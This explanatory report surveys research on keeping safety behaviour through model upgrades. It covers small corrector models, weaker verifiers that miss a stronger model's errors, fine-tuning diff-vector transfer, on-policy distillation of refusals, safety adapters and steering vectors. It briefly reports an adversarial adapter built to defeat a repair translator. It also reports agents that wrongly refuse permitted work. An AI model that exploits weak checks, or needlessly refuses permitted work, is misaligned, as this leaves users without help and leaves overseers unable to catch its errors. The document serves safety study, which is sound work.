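However, replacing the main model means building a new adapter. Like the probe, the adapter is fitted to one model's dimensions and activations, and it also has a connection for every layer. Krishna and colleagues say their adapters allow independent development of safety features, meaning that a developer can update the adapter without retraining the main model.

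Based on the reported training times, rebuilding both the classifier and the small adapter for a model of this size would take roughly three to four days on a machine with eight high-end processors. That is a modest amount of computing for a developer with access to the new model's weights, but a customer who rents the model cannot do it at all. Training was also unstable on two of the four models used for the classifier tests, and the researchers ran it three times on each of them. The developer can keep the set of training examples.

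### When the new model is better than its corrector

A corrector stays the same while the models it corrects improve, so it will eventually be much weaker than they are. It may then miss a new model's errors or replace good passages with worse ones.

Some evidence suggests that errors become harder to catch as models get larger. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, had GPT-4o mini check answers to school maths problems from models of increasing size. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion weights (95% interval: 8% to 17%) and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion (44% to 66%). The rate levelled off among the largest models tested, none of which was close to the strongest models of 2026. *Variation in Verification* (2025) suggests that this happens because stronger models make fewer of the obvious errors, such as contradicting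 themselves, that a checker finds most easily.

A better model also makes fewer errors, which partly makes up for this. Suppose an old model answers 40% of questions wrongly and its checker misses 12% of those errors. About 5% of all answers are then wrong and unnoticed. If the new model answers only 9% of questions wrongly but the checker misses 55% of those errors, the figure is still about 5%. Users would be no worse off than before, but the checker would be contributing far less.

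Once a system finds an error, it can often repair it. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) reports that a model fixed 80–97% of the errors a verifier flagged when the verifier could supply the right value from a database. When the verifier could only flag a value as unreliable, 46% of the flagged answers became correct. A small corrector without a reference source is closer to the second case, and it has to find the error first.

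*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) tested a reviewer clearly weaker than the model it reviewed. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of 100 olympiad maths problems. Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of them, then reviewed the solutions. It rejected two, changed no final answers and doubled the number of tokens used. A more capable reviewer, gpt-oss-20b, raised the number of correct answers to 64 without making any correct answer wrong. This was a pilot study with a single main model, and the weak reviewer behaved differently when given a longer prompt.

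Tanveer's reviewers wrote criticism and left the revision to the main model, which could then keep a correct answer when the criticism was mistaken. When Gemini reviewed its own work, it rejected 18 correct answers but kept 15 of them in revision. The three it changed all became wrong. Aligner lacks this protection because its rewritten answer goes straight to the user. The finance company could add some protection by having its program discard any correction that changes an amount or a date.

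Ji and colleagues report some losses. On one set of safety questions, the 7-billion-weight corrector made Llama2-70B-Chat's answers 6.6% less helpful. The smallest corrector made them 21.3% more helpful on the same questions, so the corrector's size alone does not explain the loss.

The widest gap tested was between a corrector with 2 billion weights and GPT-4 Turbo. The corrector raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 55.0% to 58.3% on a leaderboard that adjusts for answer length. This counts in favour of small correctors, but GPT-4 Turbo dates from April 2024. Nobody seems to have tested an Aligner-style corrector in 2025 or 2026 on a model as far ahead of it as GPT-6 Astra would be.

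The closest recent work, *AgentBoundary* (2026), describes a plug-in that edits an agent's written reasoning and returns it to the unchanged agent, which then chooses its next action. The plug-in redirects a harmful plan, or gets the agent to resume permitted work it had wrongly refused. The paper offers no formal guarantee, because one edited thought can change the agent's later actions and what it then observes. Any improvement depends on the agent and its environment, so a developer who replaced the agent's model would have to measure the effect again.

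A weaker corrector is most likely to remain useful for rules that take little expertise to apply. A small model can learn that the finance assistant must not forge a payslip, even if it could not prepare the household's tax return. It is less likely to notice a tax return that hides income through a series of entries that each look plausible.

The obvious remedy is to train a new corrector on a stronger model, using the old examples together with fresh answers from the new main model, but someone still has to write the corrections. Ji and colleagues could use GPT-4 for much of this work because it was stronger than the models whose answers it revised. For a model at the frontier, a company may have no stronger model to use. It could have the new model criticise its own answers, or else pay people who understand the subject well enough to find the mistakes. In Ji and colleagues' tests, self-criticism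 improved GPT-4's helpfulness more than Aligner did (+27% against +17%) but improved its harmlessness less (+15% against +27%).

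## Copying a fine-tuning change from Llama 3.0 to Llama 3.1

A corrector keeps the finance company's fraud policy in a separate model. If the company runs the main model on its own machines, it can instead try to transfer the trained behavior to the new model. With the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, it can calculate how fine-tuning changed them. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) took the changes fine-tuning had made to one model's weights and added them to the next version's weights, without further training. Their main example is Llama, a family of models that Meta lets anyone download.

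### One subtraction and one addition

The method needs three sets of weights: the old base model θ₁, its fine-tuned version θ₁′, and the new base model θ₂. Subtracting the first from the second gives the diff vector, the change that fine-tuning made:

Δ = θ₁′ − θ₁

Adding it to the new base model gives an estimate of what fine-tuning would have produced there:

θ₂′ = θ₂ + Δ

With only three weights, the calculation might look like this.

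| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Old model after fine-tuning | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Diff vector | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| New base model | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| New base model plus diff vector | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

For Llama, a program does the same with about 8 billion weights, which takes almost no computation compared with training. The two versions must have the same dimensions, so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the other.

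A low-rank adapter is a diff vector in compressed form, because the adapted matrix W + BA differs from W by exactly BA. Moving an adapter to a new model is therefore the same as adding a diff vector to that model's weights. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (Gu, Fu and colleagues) reports that adapters fine-tuned on one version of a base model often perform much worse on the updated version.

### What Llama 3.1 gained and what it missed

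Lin and colleagues took the diff vector from Meta's fine-tuning of Llama 3.0 8B into the assistant Llama 3.0 8B Instruct and added it to the Llama 3.1 8B base model. The table gives the results on IFEval and MATH. IFEval measures whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and MATH consists of competition math problems.

| Model | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|
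| Llama 3.0 base model | 34.5 | 17.3 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 76.6 | 28.8 |
| Llama 3.1 base model | 36.4 | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 base model plus the 3.0 diff vector | 83.3 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (Meta's own fine-tuning) | 80.5 | 50.3 |

On IFEval, the old diff vector did slightly better than Meta's fine-tuning of the new model. It also raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, by 15.7 points.

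A diff vector from the old model cannot contain improvements that Meta later made to its fine-tuning, and the MATH column shows the effect. Fine-tuning added 11.5 points to Llama 3.0, and the same change added 10.6 points to Llama 3.1, but Meta's newer fine-tuning added 31. The two base models were almost equally good at these problems, so most of the difference between the two Instruct models must come from those improvements.

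A transfer in the opposite direction supports this explanation. Tülu 3.1 8B, another developer's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, scores 43.3 on MATH. When Lin and colleagues added its diff vector to the older Llama 3.0 base model, the MATH score rose from 17.3 to 39.5, well above the 28.8 of Meta's own Llama 3.0 Instruct. The older base model could evidently do much better at mathematics with better fine-tuning. A company that must stay on an old model for a while might use this method to add newer training to it.

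The finance company could keep Meta's improvements by subtracting a different pair of models. If it had fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on its sample conversations, subtracting the ordinary Llama 3.0 Instruct from its version would leave only the changes from its own training. It could add those changes to Llama 3.1 Instruct, which is already better at mathematics. Lin and colleagues tried something similar with fine-tuning for particular languages. On a general knowledge test, the resulting models scored 4.7 points higher than Llama 3.1 Instruct in Malagasy and 15.5 points higher in Turkish.

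### Where the copied change stops working

Two released versions of Llama cannot show how far apart the models may be before the method fails. Lin and colleagues therefore used OLMo 2 7B, a model whose developers also published checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at different points in training. They treated five checkpoints as successive versions of a base model, fine-tuned each one, and added each diff vector to the other four. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. (The transfer scores follow from the improvements that the paper reports after further fine-tuning.)

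| Base model | Unchanged | Plus diff 1 | Plus diff 2 | Plus diff 3 | Plus diff 4 | Plus diff 5 | Fine-tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 13.2 | – | 19.0 | 14.3 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 45.1 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 19.4 | 26.6 | – | 25.0 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 50.7 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 24.4 | 32.0 | 39.8 | – | 22.6 | 24.0 | 60.4 |
| Checkpoint 4 | 64.5 | 27.5 | 25.9 | 68.6 | – | 72.9 | 75.7 |
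| Checkpoint 5 | 65.5 | 19.6 | 17.3 | 70.3 | 77.1 | – | 75.5 |

The last checkpoint scored 65.5 without a diff vector. Adding the diff vector from checkpoint 4, the one before it, raised the score to 77.1, which is 1.6 points higher than direct fine-tuning achieved. That lead is about 21 of the test's 1,319 problems, so it could be chance. The diff vector from checkpoint 1 lowered the score to 19.6, so a company that used it without testing the result would have replaced a fairly capable model with a much worse one.

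Lin and colleagues conclude that the method works best between models whose weights are close together, and works well only once the new base model is strong enough. Their results suggest that both conditions matter. The distance between checkpoints 3 and 4 is the same in either direction, yet diff 3 improved checkpoint 4 by about four points, while diff 4 made checkpoint 3 slightly worse. Strength alone is not enough either, since checkpoint 5 was the strongest of the five and the two earliest diff vectors ruined its performance. The study used only five checkpoints, all from one model, so its results cannot establish how much each condition contributes.

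Instruction following can transfer better than mathematics between models that are far apart. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues took the diff vector of the finished OLMo 2 Instruct model and added it to checkpoint 3. The IFEval score for instruction following rose from 15.7 to 68.3, close to the finished model's 75.6. The GSM8K score for mathematics rose only from 24.4 to 40.2, far below the finished model's 85.3. Fine-tuning can apparently teach a weaker model to follow instructions, but it cannot supply mathematical ability that the base model lacks. Even instruction following requires some existing ability in the base model. The same diff vector barely changed the IFEval score of a much earlier checkpoint, which did no better than guessing on a test of general knowledge.

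### Models in the same valley

Closeness here means something more specific than having similar numbers. Training is like walking downhill. The weights are the model's position, and the height of the ground is the loss, which measures how badly the model does its task.

Two models have linear mode connectivity if the straight line between their positions stays on low ground all the way. To test this, a researcher mixes the two sets of weights in different proportions and measures the loss of each mixture:

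L((1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂), for α from 0 to 1

At α = 0.5, for example, each weight is the average of the two models' corresponding weights. If all the mixtures work about as well as the two original models, the originals are in the same valley. If the mixtures work badly, a ridge separates the two originals.

A diff vector gives a direction and a distance from one starting point. The same step will probably lead somewhere similar from another starting point in the same valley, but it may lead uphill in a different valley. This explanation would put the first three OLMo checkpoints in one valley and the last two in another, since diff vectors generally helped within each group and often did harm between them. Checkpoint 3 is a partial exception, because its diff vector improved both later checkpoints.

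Two models can also be in different valleys for a reason that has nothing to do with what they have learned. A neuron, the basic unit of these models, multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function f. Suppose a tiny model has one input x and two neurons, and computes

1·f(2x) + 3·f(5x)

Swapping the neurons gives 3·f(5x) + 1·f(2x), which has the same output for every x, so the two models behave identically even though their weights are in a different order. Averaging them weight by weight gives 2·f(3.5x) + 2·f(3.5x), which is a different function. Copying a diff vector has the same problem. If fine-tuning added 0.5 to the first neuron's incoming weight, the change from 2 to 2.5 in one model would become a change from 5 to 5.5 in the other, on a neuron that computes something different.

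### Putting the neurons in the same order

Re-basin methods are designed to undo such differences in neuron order by finding the arrangement of one model's neurons that best matches the other model. Ideally, this brings both models into the same valley, or basin. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called TransFusion for transformers, the type of model behind today's language models. TransFusion applies the arrangement it finds to the diff vector, then adds the diff vector to the new model.

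Matching is harder in transformers because they divide some of their calculation among attention heads, parallel units that each combine information from different places in the input. Moving neurons from one head to another changes what the model computes, so TransFusion pairs whole heads first, then matches the neurons within each pair. It compares heads by the singular values of their matrices, which stay the same when the rows and columns are reordered, so the comparison works before the neurons have been matched.

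TransFusion needs the weights of both models and the same architecture in each, but no training examples. This would suit a company that had to delete its customers' conversations for privacy reasons. The company only has to run the matching once for each pair of base models, and can then move any number of diff vectors between them.

The improvement is small. In one experiment, Rinaldi and colleagues fine-tuned an image model to classify satellite pictures by land use, then transferred the change to a version with the same architecture but different training data. The new version classified 49.0% of the pictures correctly before the transfer. Adding the diff vector directly lowered this by 7.6 percentage points, while TransFusion raised it by 5.0. The old model had scored well above 95% after fine-tuning, so TransFusion closed only a small part of the gap.

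### Keeping only the parts that help

Another approach, GradFix, removes the components of the old diff vector that will harm the new model (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2025, *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*). It needs a few examples with correct answers and enough access to the new model to compute gradients. A gradient gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased. Its sign shows whether to raise or lower the weight to reduce the loss.

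Each example contributes one vote per weight, and the majority decides the direction. If gᵢ is the gradient for weight i, GradFix changes the weight as follows:

- by αΔᵢ, if Δᵢ has the same sign as −gᵢ
- by nothing, if it does not

The number α scales the whole change. In the earlier example with three weights, the diff vector was +0.3, −0.2 and −0.4. Suppose the loss on the examples would fall if weights 1 and 2 rose and weight 3 fell. GradFix keeps the first and last components and drops the −0.2. At α = 1, the new model's weights become 2.4, 1.3 and 0.2.

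If the votes are right, a small enough step in the remaining direction will not increase the loss on the task. A larger step might, so the researchers chose α by trying different values on a separate set of examples.

GradFix was tested on two versions of T5, an older language model. The newer version, FLAN-T5, had also received instruction training, which widened the gap between the two. With 50 labelled examples per category, GradFix averaged 58.5% across five text-classification tasks. FLAN-T5 scored 43.5% unchanged and 42.1% after plain addition of the old diff vector. Fine-tuning it on the same few examples gave 42.3%, so the diff vector contributed to GradFix's higher score. Fine-tuning on the full training data gave 89.4%.

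Better voting would close only part of that gap. The average rose to 65.9% when the researchers took the signs from a fully fine-tuned FLAN-T5, which nobody would have in practice. The new model evidently also needs changes that the old diff vector lacks, so dropping harmful components is not enough.

The choice of examples also affects which parts of the fine-tuning change are kept. If the finance company supplied only conversations about forged payslips, GradFix would keep the components that help with payslips, but it might discard others that made the old model refuse fake invoices.

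### Moving between models of different sizes

If the new model is wider than the old one, meaning that its layers produce more activations, its matrices have more rows and columns, so neither plain addition nor re-ordering can work. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026) offer a method for this case, called THESEUS, in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*.

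THESEUS compares what the models compute and not their individual weights. A program runs the same inputs through both models and records the activations at each layer. It then finds the rotation that brings the old model's activations as close as possible to the new model's. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it cannot exaggerate some parts of the change and shrink others. (When the new model is narrower, the program can carry over only the part that fits.) The new diff vector for a layer is

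Δ_new = T_out Δ T_in

where T_in converts the new model's incoming activations into the old model's coordinates, Δ applies the old change, and T_out converts the result back.

The method needs sample inputs and access to both models' activations, but no gradients. With 1,600 sample images per task, it raised a wider image model's average accuracy on eight tasks from 58.8% to 69.5%. Padding the old diff vector with zeros to fit the wider model gave 58.5%, slightly worse than leaving the model unchanged. Full fine-tuning gave 90.4%.

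THESEUS can move a change to a model with twice as many layers, though the current method is crude. The researchers stretched the old model by inserting an averaged layer after each original one, which left it with an accuracy of only 8.5%. The diff vector from the stretched model still raised the larger model's average from 73.6% to 80.2%.

The 2026 paper also compares all three methods on one pair of image models with the same architecture but different training data. The table gives the average accuracy over eight tasks.

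| Method | Needs, besides the weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New model unchanged | – | 60.3% |
| Plain addition | Nothing | 60.6% |
| TransFusion | Nothing | 61.5% |
| GradFix | 20 labelled examples per category, and gradients | 73.7% |
| THESEUS | 20 examples per category, and activations | 75.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | The full training data | 92.3% |

THESEUS achieved a little under half the improvement of full fine-tuning. GradFix did nearly as well, but depended more on choosing the right value of α. With α fixed at 1, THESEUS scored 71.2% and GradFix 54.5%. A company without labelled examples for choosing α would therefore be safer with THESEUS.

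These experiments mostly used image classification, where each answer is right or wrong. The language tests used T5, which is much smaller and older than the models in current assistants. It is still unknown whether the methods could transfer a behavior such as tactful refusal between two large language models.

### The old change as a starting point

If the company still has its training examples, it can add the diff vector first and then fine-tune. Lin and colleagues tried this on the OLMo checkpoints and found that even a bad transfer made a good starting point. Adding diff 1 had cut checkpoint 5's score to 19.6, but fine-tuning then raised it to 78.6, compared with 75.5 for fine-tuning alone. The models that started from a transfer also learned faster. THESEUS sped up training similarly on image models, which reached in 50 steps the level that ordinary fine-tuning reached in 150.

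Part of the higher score may come from more training, since the transferred model benefits from two rounds of fine-tuning and the other model from one. That would matter little to a company that has already paid for the first round.

Lin and colleagues then repeated the procedure at every checkpoint, so that each new diff vector included the earlier ones' contributions. At checkpoint 3, this chain scored 67.0, compared with 62.7 using only the previous checkpoint's own diff vector and 60.4 for ordinary fine-tuning. By checkpoint 5, the chain's lead over the simpler transfer had shrunk to 0.3 points. Over many upgrades, a chain like this could also preserve old mistakes. If the finance company corrected a bad example in its training data, the diff vector it carried forward might still include the original example's effect.

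### Who can use these methods and what they have been shown to keep

All of these methods require the model's weights, so developers can use them on their own models and companies can use them on models they have downloaded and build on, but customers who rent a model cannot use them. The methods work best when the new version is close to the old one. If a developer changes the architecture, plain addition may be impossible, and the remaining methods recover much less.

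The Llama tests in Lin and colleagues' paper measure skills and instruction-following, but no test in the paper measures safety. The appendices only add tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and instruction-following. A higher score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, doesn't show that a model is safer, because a model that keeps to a word limit more reliably may also do so when writing a letter to defraud someone.

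Meta's fine-tuning of Llama 3.0 included safety training, so the diff vector includes the effects of that training. Some of the old model's refusals may have transferred to Llama 3.1 with the vector, but the published scores cannot show how many. The THESEUS paper warns that a transferred change may also carry biases or harmful behaviour from the original fine-tuning, and recommends testing the new model for them. Other researchers have directly measured safety behaviour after transfers of this kind.

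## Reusing safety training in a different model

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training material is harmless. The finance company will probably train its new model on its own sample conversations, so any safety carried over from the old model has to survive that training too.

### Safety learned during general training

Developers usually teach a model to refuse after its general training, but in safety pretraining they change the general training text. SafeLM-1.7B, a small model introduced in *Safety Pretraining* (2025), was trained partly on web pages that its developers had scored for risk. They rewrote moderately unsafe pages as safe text with more context, and turned the most unsafe ones into educational articles and conversations in which an assistant refuses.

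Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, compared SafeLM with SmolLM2-1.7B, its counterpart that had ordinary general training. After both models had received the same safety fine-tuning, the researchers trained them on the GSM8K maths problems. SmolLM2's rate of harmful answers to harmful requests rose from 2.6% to 14.2%, and SafeLM's from 0.2% to 0.8%. Shang and colleagues use the term native safety for safety that comes from general training and lasts through later training like this.

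Native safety is expensive because the developer has to train a model from scratch. SafeLM is also a poor assistant. It averaged 27.4% on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 48.0% for SmolLM2. On one of these, a general knowledge test with four options per question, it scored 26.6%, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. Shang and colleagues therefore asked whether a more capable model could learn SafeLM's refusals without its weaknesses.

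Part of SafeLM's original protection is outside its weights, in a special procedure for choosing tokens (text fragments) when the model writes. The procedure works with tags that SafeLM's developers placed in harmful training text, and according to *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), the tags are much less effective without it. Shang and colleagues didn't use the procedure in their main safety tests, where each model always wrote its most probable token.

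### The new model answers and the safer one scores

In distillation, the model that learns is the student and the model it imitates is the teacher. Here the teacher is SafeLM, before any fine-tuning. In on-policy distillation, the student learns from answers it has written itself:

1. The student receives a prompt from SafeLM's safety texts and writes an answer of up to 256 tokens.
2. At each position in the answer, the teacher reads what the student has written so far and computes a probability for each possible next token.
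3. The program compares these probabilities with the student's own and adjusts the student's weights to bring the two closer. The teacher's weights stay fixed.

If p(v) is the student's probability for token v and q(v) is the teacher's, the gap at one position is

D = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

When both models have the same vocabulary, the sum covers the student's 16 most probable tokens, and each model's probabilities for those tokens are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a user asks for a forged payslip and only two first words are possible. The student gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 and "Sorry" 0.2, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The gap is about 1.36. If training moves the student to 0.3 and 0.7, the gap falls to about 0.15.

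SafeLM can only continue text at this stage, so a student that learned only from it might become a worse assistant. The researchers therefore gave the gap a weight of 0.7 and added ordinary fine-tuning on sample conversations with a weight of 0.3. When they left out the sample conversations for one student, its average test score fell from 51.1% to 47.4% and its safety became less durable.

In off-policy distillation, the student learns from answers that the teacher wrote. A safe teacher would rarely start an answer with "Sure, here is your payslip", so the student gets little practice recovering from such a start. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers during training, so it can make that mistake, and the teacher's probabilities then train it to return to a refusal.

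The table gives the results for students that started from SmolLM2. Harmful answers are averaged over four collections of harmful requests, and ability over the four tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model and training | Harmful answers before maths training | Harmful answers after it | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM itself, after safety fine-tuning | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2, safety fine-tuning only | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
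| SmolLM2, on-policy, from a teacher without safety pretraining | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |
| SmolLM2, off-policy, from SafeLM | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| SmolLM2, on-policy, from SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |

Every model in the table looked safe before the maths training, but only the student that had learned on-policy from SafeLM kept most of its safety afterwards. Its average ability was no lower than SmolLM2's.

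This is a problem for a company that saves its old model's answers before retiring it, because training on saved answers is off-policy distillation. On-policy distillation requires the old model to keep running while the new one trains, and to supply its probabilities as well as its text. The finance company's fraud policy also came from late fine-tuning, so its old model resembles the teacher in the third row. Distillation might pass the policy on, but it would probably be as easy to disturb in the new model as it was in the old one.

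### Students with a different vocabulary

Shang and colleagues also used SafeLM to teach two larger models from another developer, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B. These models have a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. SafeLM's tokenizer treats "ammonium" as one token, while Llama's splits it into "ammon" and "ium". Pairing the two models' tokens by position would compare every later token in the sentence with the wrong one.

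An existing method called GOLD groups the student's and teacher's tokens so that matching groups cover the same text, then multiplies the probabilities within each group. If the student gives "ammon" a probability of 0.5 and then "ium" 0.9, the pair gets 0.45, which GOLD can compare with the teacher's probability for "ammonium". It directly compares tokens that are in both vocabularies. For the rest, it can only sort each model's probabilities from largest to smallest and compare them in that order.

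| Student and training | Harmful answers before maths training | Harmful answers after it | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, safety fine-tuning only | 0.6% | 18.7% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, tokens paired by position | 1.1% | 23.6% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GOLD | 1.7% | 11.6% | 51.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, safety fine-tuning only | 0.5% | 16.7% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, GOLD | 0.4% | 11.9% | 54.5% |

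A small, weak teacher can evidently make a larger model's safety more durable, but the benefit is smaller than for SmolLM2. For the 8-billion-weight student, nearly all of the benefit comes from one of the four collections, where distillation reduced harmful answers after the maths training from 28% to 10%. On another, JailbreakBench, the distilled student did slightly worse than the ordinary one (18% against 15%).

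The protection also has limits when the later training data is itself harmful, and the students inherited only part of their teacher's resistance to it. Shang and colleagues replaced some of the maths problems with unsafe questions and answers, then tested the SmolLM2 students on new unsafe questions from the same source. With 10% harmful data, the distilled student gave harmful answers 51.0% of the time and the ordinary one 57.4%. From 20% upwards the two differed little, while the teacher, SafeLM, still gave harmful answers only 23.2% of the time at 20%.

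The researchers also used SafeLM, a text-only model, to teach a model that also reads images. After later training on science questions, the image model gave harmful answers to 8.8% of harmful requests, compared with 33.3% after ordinary safety training. Another experiment used a teacher whose developers had removed dangerous biology from its training text. When the researchers trained its student on maths, the student regained almost none of the knowledge it had unlearned, but it scored lower on general ability than a model treated with a standard unlearning method.

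SafeLM was the only safety-pretrained teacher in the main experiments, and the largest student dates from 2024. The researchers also do not report testing how often the students refuse harmless requests. The ability tests would not reveal this, because a model has little reason to refuse their maths, knowledge and reasoning questions.

### An adapter made by damaging a safe model

*SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) stores safety in an adapter that a developer makes once and attaches many times, whereas on-policy distillation retrains the whole student model. The adapter is designed for companies whose model loses some of its safety each time they fine-tune it on new data.

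To make the adapter, Wang and colleagues first damage a copy of a safe model by fine-tuning it on 320 harmful examples. They then attach a low-rank adapter to every layer of the damaged copy, freeze the copy's weights, and train the adapter to make the copy behave like the safe original again. On harmful requests, they train the adapter to produce safe answers and match the original's probabilities. They also train it on harmless examples so that it doesn't disturb ordinary answers. Like a diff vector, the adapter represents the difference between two versions of a model, but it is trained rather than calculated by subtraction.

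Some layers' adapters may do little for safety or interfere with other tasks. The researchers therefore measure the average size of each layer's activations on harmful text, μ_h, and on harmless text, μ_b, and give the layer a score:

c = max(μ_h − γμ_b, 0)

The number γ sets how heavily activity on harmless text counts against a layer. At γ = 1, a layer whose activity averages 12 on harmful text and 9 on harmless text scores 3. Wang and colleagues keep the adapters for the highest-scoring 70% of layers, about 20 of the 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. That model gave fewer harmful answers with these adapters than with adapters for the same number of randomly chosen layers.

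For each newly fine-tuned model, the company adjusts only one number per selected layer, which scales the layer's adapter. Every number starts at 1, and training uses 64 harmful requests and 64 harmless examples from the model's new task. One penalty keeps the numbers close to 1, and another pushes them towards 0 so that an adapter has less effect if it does not help.

Most of the benefit comes from reusing the adapters, even without readjusting them. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, the fine-tuned models gave harmful answers to 49.6% of harmful requests on average. Attaching the selected adapters unchanged cut this to 36.0%, and readjusting them cut it further to 34.6%.

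Wang and colleagues tested five models, each fine-tuned separately for four tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic. Fine-tuning raised the average rate of harmful answers from 32.2% to 39.9%. SafeGene lowered it to 28.4%, with almost no change in accuracy on the tasks. The reduction ranged from 21.5 percentage points for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 4.4 for Llama-3-8B.

For the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, two judges both found fewer harmful answers after SafeGene, but their starting rates differed by more than a factor of ten. The main judge rated about 43% of answers harmful before SafeGene and 32% after. The second judge, checking a sample of 2,400 answers, rated 80 harmful before SafeGene and 11 after (3.3% and 0.5%).

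SafeGene requires compatible architectures, and the researchers tested each adapter only on fine-tuned copies of the model it came from. They made separate adapters for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 and did not try either adapter on the other model. Their results support reusing an adapter when a company retrains its current model, but they do not show that it would work on the next model version.

### A translator for unsafe adapters

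A company may also download an adapter from someone who trained it on, say, legal texts and never taught it to refuse harmful requests. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) repair such adapters with Neural Weight Translation, in which a network takes an adapter's weights and produces a corrected set.

The researchers train pairs of adapters, one on material from a professional field and the other on the same material plus safety examples. The translator learns to turn the first into the second. It blends the outputs of two networks, one that better preserves expertise and one that adds more safety. With a finished translator, users can repair an adapter without any training examples. But each base model needs its own translator, trained on its own pairs.

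Across seven base models, the translator cut harmful answers from about 70% to 13%, and the repaired adapters' answers to ordinary questions stayed fairly close to the originals. On 14 adapters from a public site, harmful answers fell only from 49.2% to 34.9%, and two adapters became slightly worse. The method doesn't stop an author who has the translator and designs an adapter to defeat it. One such adapter answered 85.0% of harmful questions after translation, compared with 2.5% without the attack.

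Arazzi and colleagues also compared the corrections for different fields using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The average between fields was only 0.03, so the change that makes a medical adapter safe is almost unrelated to the one that makes a legal adapter safe. They conclude that no single fixed correction can repair every adapter.

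SafeGene, however, used one set of adapters to improve models trained for four different tasks. This may be because its models had already learned to refuse and had lost only part of that training, while Arazzi and colleagues started from base models that had never learned to refuse. Neither team tested the other's method.

### Moving a direction between models of different sizes

The corrections look unrelated in the weights, but their effects on activations are more similar. Arazzi and colleagues found that repairing an adapter shifted the model's activations on harmful requests along a direction associated with refusal. A program can also use such a direction to control a model without changing its weights. While the model writes, the program adds a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at one layer. If h is the activations, v the vector and α its strength, the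 next layer receives h + αv. Subtracting a vector for toxicity makes toxic language less likely.

A larger model usually has longer lists of activations, so a vector from a smaller model is too short to use in it. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) translate the vector using the models' shared vocabulary. Every language model stores a list of numbers for each token and compares it with the model's final activations to score how likely that token is to come next. These stored lists are also longer in larger models, but tokens often have similar positions relative to one another in models from the same family.

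Lee and colleagues sample 100,000 tokens. If sᵢ is a token's list in the source model and tᵢ is its list in the target, they find the matrix A that minimizes

Σ ‖Asᵢ − tᵢ‖²

The mapping A comes from ordinary least squares, the calculation that fits a straight line to points on a graph, used here with many more dimensions. Multiplying the original steering vector v by A gives the translated vector, Av, and neither model needs any training. The mapping is calculated from the models' last step, but it can work at earlier layers because each layer adds its output to the activations it received, so a change made early can still reach the end.

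The researchers tested the method on GPT-2, an older family of models in four sizes, using 1,199 prompts known to produce toxic text. In most cases, a vector from another size had an effect similar to that of the target model's own vector. In Llama 3, they moved vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal and flattery, from models with 1 and 3 billion weights to one with 8 billion. Most of these vectors also had effects similar to those of the larger model's own vectors.

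The Llama test measured only which of two prepared answers the model was more likely to choose, so it shows little about how the model would refuse a real request. A company would also have to find the right steering strength for each target model. Lee and colleagues used 20 for the three smaller GPT-2 models and 4 for the largest. They did not measure whether steering harmed the models' other abilities.

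The mapping also needs the two models' token lists to have similar arrangements. All the transfers were between models with the same tokenizer, but a shared tokenizer does not guarantee this similarity. The Gemma 2 models share a tokenizer, yet their token lists were much less alike, for reasons the researchers could not explain. If a new version has a different tokenizer, the program lacks a complete set of matching tokens for calculating A.

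### What an upgrade would require

| Method | What the models must share | What needs retraining | Tests on unfamiliar requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | Neither architecture nor tokenizer | The whole new model | Four collections of harmful requests, before and after later fine-tuning |
| SafeGene | Compatible architecture; tested only on copies of one model | One number per selected layer; the whole adapter for an incompatible model | Three collections, with one request per conversation |
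| Neural Weight Translation | The same base model | Nothing for a new adapter; the translator for a new base model | New professional fields, public adapters and disguised requests |
| Steering vectors | The same tokenizer and similar token lists | Nothing, but someone must calculate the mapping and choose a strength | Prompts that invite toxic text, and two-choice questions |

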